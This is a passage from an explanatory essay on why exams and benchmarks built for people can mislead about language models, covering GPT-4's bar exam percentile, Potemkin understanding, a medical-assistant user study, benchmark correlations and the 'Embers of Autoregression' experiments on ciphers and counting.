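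A pocket calculator is a more extreme case. If it scored 4 standard deviations above the human average on the arithmetic test, the formula would predict a vocabulary score 0.56 × 4 = 2.24 standard deviations above average, but a calculator has no vocabulary. Its arithmetic score comes entirely from the specific part. No one could have learned this from the human data, because nobody in the data was good at arithmetic in the way a calculator is.

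A language model is far less specialised than a person and may well be excellent at both vocabulary and arithmetic, but the human loadings are no evidence for this. To learn how well one ability predicts another in models, researchers need scores from models. They may also need different tests. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about measuring what AI systems can do, compares this to giving children and adults different tests.

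### What examiners can take for granted

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. It depends on who takes the test and how, as well as on the questions. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, written from the viewpoint of school assessment, argues that a score matters only for what someone can infer from it. A candidate who saw the exam paper the night before may get every question right, but the exam board will disqualify her because her score no longer supports the usual inferences.

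Exam boards ban some ways of scoring well without the ability being tested, but they need no rules against methods that no human candidate could manage. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that examiners assume, for example, that nobody has memorised large parts of the internet. A law student has limited time to revise and forgets much of what she reads. She can't memorise thousands of worked answers, so it's easier for her to learn the principles and apply them. A good mark is therefore evidence that she understands the principles. A model trained on a large share of the world's published text may have less need to learn them.

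*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares GPT-4 taking the bar exam to someone taking a closed-book exam with the book open. The comparison is loose, because a model without a search tool can't look up a page and may reproduce its training text incorrectly. Still, the exam limits human candidates in a way that it doesn't limit the model.

Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on problems published later. Even if the later problems were harder, that would not easily explain a sharp drop right where the training data ended. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because developers keep most of their training data private.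 *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised the suspicion that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data, and noted that the company had not revealed even the model's size.

Examiners can avoid contamination by writing new questions, and researchers can look for it by altering familiar ones. But a model can still rely on memorisation when the questions are new, because new exam papers usually resemble old ones. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* considers contamination the smaller problem. It objects more strongly that exams designed for humans are the wrong measure for language models, which solve problems differently.

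### GPT-4's bar exam result

OpenAI's claim about the bar exam is a good test of these concerns because researchers have examined it closely. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of Uniform Bar Exam takers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both halves in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The total, 298, is above the pass mark of 270 in most states that use the exam.

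According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 took the July 2022 bar exam. Its training had stopped by then, so it is unlikely to have seen the essay questions. Earlier exposure is harder to rule out for the multiple-choice questions, which Martínez describes as official questions that anyone can buy.

The percentile is less secure than the score. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the figure near 90 matches a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below other candidates. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

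| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. (Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed, rather than the 45th.) VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. But both sides agree that GPT-4 passed.

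Martínez also doubts the marks for the written answers. Katz and colleagues marked the essays without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that Maryland calls good, but the marks those samples received aren't publicly known. In the study's favour, other lawyers who marked some of the essays blind gave the same marks or higher. But if the true written score were only 9 points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 15th percentile of people who passed to below the 5th.

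GPT-4's score also depends on how the request is worded, so its percentile describes the model together with a particular prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6% accuracy, compared with 75.7% originally. He then tried a bare request to answer each question, which gave 70.9%, and a detailed one with worked examples, which gave 79.5%. Among people who passed, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

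Even an undisputed percentile wouldn't show what GPT-4 could do in a law office. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers don't spend their time answering multiple-choice questions. Essay writing is closer to their work, and Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, notes that GPT-4 was weakest there. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review of AI in law which found that the capabilities with the most impact on legal work are also the hardest to measure. For example, an exam can't easily test whether a lawyer will notice that a client has left something out.

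The exam leaves these things out for people too, and Martínez doubts that it measures human lawyers well. But in most American states a human candidate has already spent three years at law school, so a pass leaves less unchecked than it did for GPT-4. Later models may well score higher, but the same exam would still not test what it omits.

### Potemkin understanding

Even an exam made entirely of new questions relies on the fact that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a precise condition for when a test designed for people also works for models.

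Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands what a haiku is, a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. There are 1,024 ways to sort ten poems into haikus and non-haikus, and only one is right. But suppose also that pupils misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three-line poem. The teacher then needs to show the pupil only one poem, with lines of five, eight and five syllables. Both kinds of confused pupil will call it a haiku, so a pupil who rejects it must understand the concept.

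The same question is nearly useless for testing a system that might sort the poems in any of the 1,024 ways. If the teacher's poem is one of the ten, 512 of the sortings correctly reject it, but 511 of those are wrong about at least one other poem.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation, *H* the set of interpretations that people might hold, and *M* the set that models might hold. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set as a minimal set of questions such that anyone who holds an interpretation in *H* and answers them all correctly must hold *c*. They prove that a keystone set also works for models if *M* = *H*. (It is enough for *M* to be a subset of *H*, so that any mistaken interpretation a model might hold is one a person might hold too.) If a model answers the keystone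 questions correctly without holding *c*, it has what they call Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Exam scores are still useful for models, because a model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an exam should get about 95% on further questions of the same kind. Users need the extra condition on *M* when they use the score to predict how well the model will apply the same knowledge in other ways, which is what they usually care about.

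Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models that define a concept correctly fail to use it. They started with definitions, reasoning that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging examples, writing their own, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

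The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 28% of the examples they were asked to judge, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The reported "potemkin rate" for judging examples is 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, did no better overall than the others.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem. When asked afterwards, it recognised that its words did not rhyme. The researchers tested for this kind of inconsistency by asking models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them in a separate query which it was. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. The rate ranged from about 32% for GPT-4o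 to under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini, so not every model is prone to this form of inconsistency.

One objection to the measure is that a single definition may be too easy a test of understanding, since a pupil can recite one without understanding it. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which models also had to judge several examples correctly. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions.

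A harder objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The argument depends on what a person with a correct definition would do, but the researchers didn't test people on the tasks. Instead, they give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhyme but less so for psychological biases, where models had to decide whether posts from an online forum showed a bias such as the sunk cost fallacy. Many people can define that fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. If people made errors at similar rates, the models' errors would not be evidence of Potemkin understanding.

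The measure also counts every error as a misunderstanding, though some may be slips. A person who writes a bad rhyme usually notices and changes it, but GPT-4o wrote its answer in a single pass with no draft to correct, so its error might be a failure of performance rather than competence. The researchers' second, automated measure has a similar weakness. Models answered questions from MMLU, wrote and answered related questions, and then marked their own answers. By this measure, about 31% of their marks were wrong (the paper reports 0.62, again doubled). The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, but careless marking would produce the same disagreements.

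The condition on keystone sets applies whatever the true rate is. The experiments make it likely that the models of 2024 and early 2025 sometimes violated it, but without human results they can't show how often.

### Medical knowledge, with and without a patient

In medicine, researchers have directly compared models' exam-style knowledge with what happens when people use them. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their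 own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

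The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, much less often than when they were tested without users. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and users' choices among them were not much more accurate.

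Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

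A doctor who passes a licensing exam has usually also learned to interview patients, who often don't know which symptoms matter. In people, then, the exam is again evidence of a skill it doesn't test. However, the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall the models caused, because no group of participants chatted with a human doctor. Some of the same losses might have occurred with one. The participants were also acting out scenarios rather than suffering from the symptoms. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether users would benefit.

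Bean and colleagues had a second model play the patient, an approach developers might use to avoid the cost of human trials. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Such a simulation relies on the assumption that a model will make a patient's mistakes, such as leaving out an important symptom, and that assumption failed here.

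More recent evidence also suggests that models are relatively weak at interviewing patients. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with psychiatric trainees and experts in simulated consultations. On five objective measures, trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialist medical model, and experts 37 points higher. Experts also received higher ratings for interviewing quality. But the best models matched or beat the experts in ratings of diagnostic rigour, choice of treatment and expressed empathy. The patients were simulated, so these results may not carry over to real ones either.

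Most clinical research on AI can't settle such questions. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by R&D World, cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

### Why benchmark scores correlate across models

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so a test score gives some information about a model beyond the test itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. All three medians are higher than the 0.56 in the vocabulary and arithmetic example.

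Other studies have found the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, expected models' scores to correlate because people's do, and found a single general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. The number and nature of the factors are less certain. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor and a much smaller one, which seemed to separate models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and mathematics.

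This is a serious reply to the argument about human loadings, because these correlations come from models. A new model that ranks near the top on one benchmark will probably rank near the top on others, and we can predict this without assuming that the model resembles a person.

However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that part of the correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size predicts children's vocabulary because both increase with age. Among models released in the same month, one benchmark may predict another less well.

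A common factor across models also says nothing about whether they find the same tasks hard as people do. To see why, consider these invented scores:

| | Olympiad problems solved | Clock faces read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 50% | 25% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% |
| Average person | 2% | 90% |

Scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly across the three models, with Model C the best at both and Model A the worst, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model does worse on the clocks than on the olympiad problems, even though people find the clocks far easier.

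Now add 50 percentage points to each model's clock score, giving 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is still perfect, but every model now finds the clocks easier, as people do. The correlation can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on how far each model is above or below the models' average on each test. To describe the actual scores, the one-factor model needs another term:

score = average for the test + loading × general ability + specific part

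Correlations between test scores don't depend on each test's average, which reflects how hard models find the test. So a strong common factor supports the human-profile assumption only in part. It is evidence that the abilities benchmarks measure go together, but not that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale and takes their difficulty into account. Epoch AI assumes that one number can describe each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, much as chess players and puzzles each have a rating. But it estimates difficulty from models' scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models do badly on it, even if people find it easy.

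The index also covers only what benchmarks measure. Reiter observes that few people use language models to solve the mathematics problems or answer the complex science questions that fill the standard benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore describes the common factor as a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability. Other things being equal, an organisation can reasonably prefer the model with the higher index, but it can't learn from the index which tasks to give that model.

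*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried adding human results to the same scale as the models. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both, and the paper replaced the single capability with four separate skills. Other researchers rate each task by the abilities it requires.

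## How the probability of a task and its answer affects accuracy

Benchmark scores can show that models and people find different tasks hard, but they give no reason for the difference and little help in guessing where a model will fail next. One way to guess is to start from how developers train the models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a system trained mainly to predict the next word of ordinary text will carry traces of that training into everything else it does, including tasks that have nothing to do with predicting text. They call these traces embers. (The name answers a paper from the same year which claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence.)

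### Predicting errors from the training task

Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so they would expect it to remember places better than a related bird that relies less on buried food, and experiments support this. The same reasoning can predict weaknesses, such as back pain in people, who walk on two legs although the mammal body evolved for walking on four.

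McCoy and colleagues apply this to language models. A model has to predict words, its examples come from internet text, and it has to do the job with a neural network, which learns from statistics. From these facts they derive three predictions about tasks that have exactly one right answer, where probability ought to make no difference:

- Task probability is how often ordinary text contains examples of a task. Models should do better on a common task than on a rare one that is no more complicated.
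- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. Models should do better when the correct answer is likely text.
- Input probability is how likely the question's text is. Models should sometimes do better with likely inputs, but this should matter less than the output.

The claim is always that one thing is harder for a language model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one. So a clever prompt that gets a model through a rare task doesn't refute the argument. Equal accuracy on the common and the rare task would count against it, as long as the model made enough mistakes for a difference to show. For this reason, the researchers mostly used plain prompts and chose tasks that the models of the time often got wrong.

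They also considered only next-word prediction, because it was by far the longest stage of training, so their predictions leave out any effects of reinforcement learning.

### Why a likely answer has an advantage

The argument is easiest to follow with a coded message. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, the model has to find the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, rewrites that probability as

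P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The coded message is the same for every candidate answer, so dividing by P(input) can't change which candidate comes first. The best answer is therefore the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate fits the coded text. The second is the prior, which measures how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the coded text.

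A shift cipher allows only one correct decoding. In theory, every other candidate has a likelihood of zero, so multiplying by the prior makes no difference. But a network that has learned from examples seldom assigns a likelihood of exactly zero. It gives a small likelihood to decodings that are almost correct, and the prior can then affect which decoding it produces.

Suppose a message decodes to "My sister married a sawyer". A sawyer saws timber for a living, and few sentences mention one. "My sister married a lawyer" differs by a single letter and is much more likely as text. With invented numbers:

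| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... a sawyer" (correct) | 0.7 | 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| "... a lawyer" (wrong) | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The code favours the sawyer by 70 to 1, but the prior favours the lawyer by 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds favour the lawyer by about 14 to 1. If the message had been about a lawyer, and the two likelihoods had been reversed, the odds would have favoured the lawyer by 70,000 to 1. A model equally skilled at decoding both messages would almost always get the lawyer message right and the sawyer message wrong.

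A model more skilled with the code would avoid this error. If the likelihood of the lawyer fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, its product would be 10⁻¹³, and the sawyer would be seven times as probable. The prior therefore reduces accuracy most when the model is unsure of the code.

This also explains the prediction about task probability. A model trained on few examples of a task will estimate the likelihood poorly, so its answer will depend more on the prior. A rare input can also make the estimates worse, but only if the model relies on having seen that particular input in training. Neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones, so McCoy and colleagues expected this to happen only occasionally. The probability of the output, by contrast, matters whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is nearly always.

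The argument describes how a good predictor of text would behave. It is not a claim that a model really computes a likelihood and a prior, since a network may produce the same behavior in another way. The argument gives reasons to expect certain errors, but only experiments can show whether models make them.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

Of the 25 possible shifts, three are much more common than the rest in a large sample of web text. People in online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and many writers have since used the same one. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining how the cipher works.

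McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher, testing every shift. They told it the shift and gave it a worked example each time. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It got about half right at a shift of 13 and less than 3% at every other shift.

This is an especially clear failure of the assumption that language models have a human profile of abilities. We would expect a person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 to manage 2, because the same method works for all three and hardly anyone could decode the others without understanding it. GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3 didn't show that it had a method it could apply to a shift of 2. It did have the spelling skill that decoding requires, since it spelled 99.9% of a thousand words correctly in a separate test.

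GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which fits the prediction less well because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web sample. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents from the sample, but outsiders can't check this.

Similar gaps appear between other pairs of tasks. One pair consists of Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so that "frog" becomes "ogfray", and an invented version that adds "uv" instead. Another consists of the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is common, and a rare calculation that has no special use.

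| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into the "uv" version | 13% |

Some of the rare versions are probably a little harder for people too. Most of us would be slower at sorting words in reverse, since we learn the alphabet forwards. The researchers used number sorting as a check. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order for numbers appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

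Pig Latin provides an even closer comparison because its variants treat most words identically, so they can hardly differ in complexity. They differ on words that begin with a vowel, such as "and", which can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". GPT-4 translated whole sentences with 42% accuracy in the most common variant and 23% in a rare one.

In October 2024, PNAS published a shorter version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, which added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The pattern mostly held, although Gemini 1.0 failed at shift ciphers altogether. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, so it may have learned something closer to a general method, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

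### Likely and unlikely answers

To test how an answer's probability affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues needed answers that varied in probability but took the same amount of work to produce. They began with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make a less likely set, they used another language model to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" To make the least likely set, they shuffled all of those words except the first and last, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

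Decoding a sentence from rot-13 takes the same steps whether the sentence is ordinary or shuffled, but GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to restore sentences whose word order had been reversed, it scored 97% on ordinary sentences and 53% on shuffled ones. When it translated Pig Latin back into English, it scored 83% and 28%. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 had to form a word from the first letters of other words. It got 76% right when the answer was a common word and 67% when it was a rare one.

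Another experiment tested a more demanding prediction from the argument, about which wrong answers the model would give. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely one, encoded the result in rot-13, and asked the models to decode it. In one sentence, people chanted some names for security reasons, and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In another, a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one, as the example of the sawyer and the lawyer would suggest.

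At shifts that GPT-4 could barely decode, its answers sometimes had no connection with the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is also expected, because when the model gets almost no information from the code, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior probability of the text, which is very high for famous quotations.

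Models sometimes replace a word with a rarer one. GPT-4, for example, once decoded "decision" as "decryption". The instructions mentioned ciphers, which probably made words about ciphers more likely in the answer. The relevant probability therefore depends on the whole prompt as well as on how common a phrase is in general.

### Counting to 30 and to 29

In one example from the same paper, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29. Writers use 30 much more often than 29. A single pair proves little, but the researchers also tested lists of every length from 1 to 100.

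If counting were hard for GPT-4 in the way it is hard for people, we would expect its accuracy to depend mainly on the length of the list. For lists of words, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the length of the list and 0.84 with how often that number appears in web text (both in absolute value). Small numbers tend to be more common, so McCoy and colleagues also compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours, which keeps the average length the same. The models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

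More recent work suggests that the frequency of numbers does not fully explain counting errors. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven downloadable models identical lists of 3 to 15 items to count. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was right on every list in one group of ten-item lists but on only 5% of the corresponding eleven-item lists, where it often gave a nearby even number instead. Llama 3.1 tended to count too low, and OLMo 2 repeatedly gave the same few mid-range numbers.

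The commonest wrong answer from OLMo 2 was 11, which is an odd favourite if frequency decides, since 10 is the more frequent number. Ait Hou and colleagues counted numbers in a sample of that model's training documents and did not find the cause there. Lists of random letters and digits were also easier for all seven models than lists of common words, so unfamiliar items did not make counting harder. (They may have been easier to tell apart.)

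The researchers then trained a simple statistical tool to estimate the count from the model's internal activity just before it answered. When the model's answer was wrong, the tool still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. The right number was apparently available inside the model but didn't make it into the answer. This agrees with the general idea that something other than the count influences the output, though what that is seems to differ from model to model.

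### When the question itself is unlikely

As McCoy and colleagues had predicted, the probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did. GPT-4 correctly converted 21% of ordinary English sentences into rot-13, compared with 11% of shuffled ones. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance when it reversed words, translated into Pig Latin or formed acronyms.

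Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. Yet GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding into ordinary English and 21% when encoding into gibberish. Unlikely text was evidently a bigger obstacle in the answer than in the question.

The input mattered a great deal on one task, recalling public figures' birthdays. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the figures whom people mention most often online, and for 23% of those they mention least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the fact had to be in the model's training data. People also know more about the famous, so this result would surprise only a user who assumed that the chatbot was looking the answers up, which the versions in the experiment could not do.

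The form of a question can be unlikely even when its content is ordinary. GPT-4 multiplied 46% of pairs of three-digit numbers correctly when they appeared as digits. When the same numbers appeared as words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"), it got 17% right. A person would find the capitals tiresome, but would probably convert the words to digits and then do the same multiplication.

### What a chain of thought changes

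All these results come from models that had to answer more or less at once, without a chain of thought. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studied how much a chain of thought helps, using single seven-letter words at all 25 shifts.

GPT-4 got nothing right at most shift values when asked for the answer directly. It averaged 32% when the prompt made it decode one letter at a time. Writing out the steps was essential. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, accuracy fell back to about the level without any steps.

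The chain of thought also made GPT-4's pattern of difficulty more like a person's. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and recovered as it approached 25. This makes sense for someone who counts along the alphabet in the shorter direction, because each extra place is another chance to slip, and going back 25 places is the same as going forward 1. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest for someone counting this way because it is the furthest in either direction. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation, because 13 is the most common shift in web text.

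The probability of the answer still mattered too. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" and 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw". The researchers recorded whether the letters in its steps were right as well as whether its final answer was. For 100 items of each kind, the results were:

| Correct answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
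|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense string | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

The steps spelled out the correct answer for 16 items of each kind, so by this measure GPT-4 was no better at working through common words. The gap opened when it turned its steps into an answer. If the steps read S, T, A, Z, a model may finish with "STAY". This rescues it when the Z was a mistake and ruins a correct answer when the word really was "STAZ". (The table counts a chain with one wrong letter the same as one with seven, so the steps for common words may have been closer to right.)

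When the researchers posed the same problem with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could evidently do the arithmetic that decoding requires. The model seems to have had this competence but not reliably used it in its performance on letters. A user who had watched it solve the number version would have had good reason to expect better results with letters.

### A model trained to reason

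In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Part of its training went beyond predicting text, so one might expect its accuracy to depend less on how probable a task and its answer are. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of their earlier tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1-preview did much better than the older models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. GPT-4 scored 3% at joining the second letters of words, while o1-preview scored 99.9%, close to its 100% for first letters. Across five pairs of tasks, o1-preview's scores on the common and rare versions were nearly the same.

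But a difference can't show up when scores are so close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters to sort them, and it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. They also gave it less likely sentences to decode. It had decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well on ordinary sentences, but on unlikely ones it did better at 13, the common shift.

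The effect of output probability was visible without any such adjustment. o1-preview's decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model used more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely, in all four tasks that tested this. It also used far more for second letters than for first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. The length hardly differed for three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks. Still, token counts can show that one task is harder for a model than another when accuracy no longer does.

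McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect of probability. A reasoning model still writes its chain of thought and its answer as probable text. It may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions look. They could not test either explanation because the chains of thought were hidden.

### Evidence from later models

A limited search turned up no direct repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest test is a little older. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave shift ciphers to GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, in December 2024. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o decoded the following shares correctly:

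| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

For English words, the common shift was again the easiest, and English was easier than nonsense at every shift. GPT-4o was far better than GPT-4 at rare shifts, probably because it wrote out the letter substitutions without being asked. When it had to encode text instead, it did not write out these steps, and it correctly encoded 64% of the English texts at a shift of 3 and none at 6 or 9.

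Musawi and Lu attribute the results to contamination, supposing that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common words. A strong prior for English text would produce much the same results, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also overlap, since common words are both more likely as answers and more likely to have appeared in coded form. With only 25 texts in each group, the small differences between shifts for nonsense words mean very little.

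*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. GPT-5.4 got one of the items wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

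This is hard to reconcile with *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of published work, which concludes that robust counting "remains elusive for current models". Surely part of the reason is that a survey collects studies of models that are a year or more old. On the other hand, the letter-counting test had only five items, and counting letters has become such a familiar trick question that it may no longer be a rare task. As people write about a failure, examples of the task enter later training data, and the task becomes more probable.

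None of these results test whether unlikely answers are still harder for the newest models. At 99.3% accuracy there are too few errors to compare, as there were with o1-preview. If the argument is right, the effect should reappear when the task is hard enough. The evidence is strong for models from 2023 and 2024, and it's reasonable to expect smaller effects, on harder tasks, for those from 2026, but nobody seems to have measured them.

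### People also do better with plausible content

This pattern is arguably quite human. Many people will accept the argument "All mammals breathe. Whales breathe. So whales are mammals" because they know that the conclusion is true. If the argument is about lizards instead of whales, almost everyone sees that the reasoning is faulty, although its form is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect, and Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show such effects on reasoning tasks, as humans do.

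People overlook misprints because they see the word they expect, and a tired clerk copying "sawyer" might well write "lawyer". McCoy and colleagues cite studies in which people, too, did better on a task they had trained for than on a similar new one, and others in which people processed probable sentences more easily.

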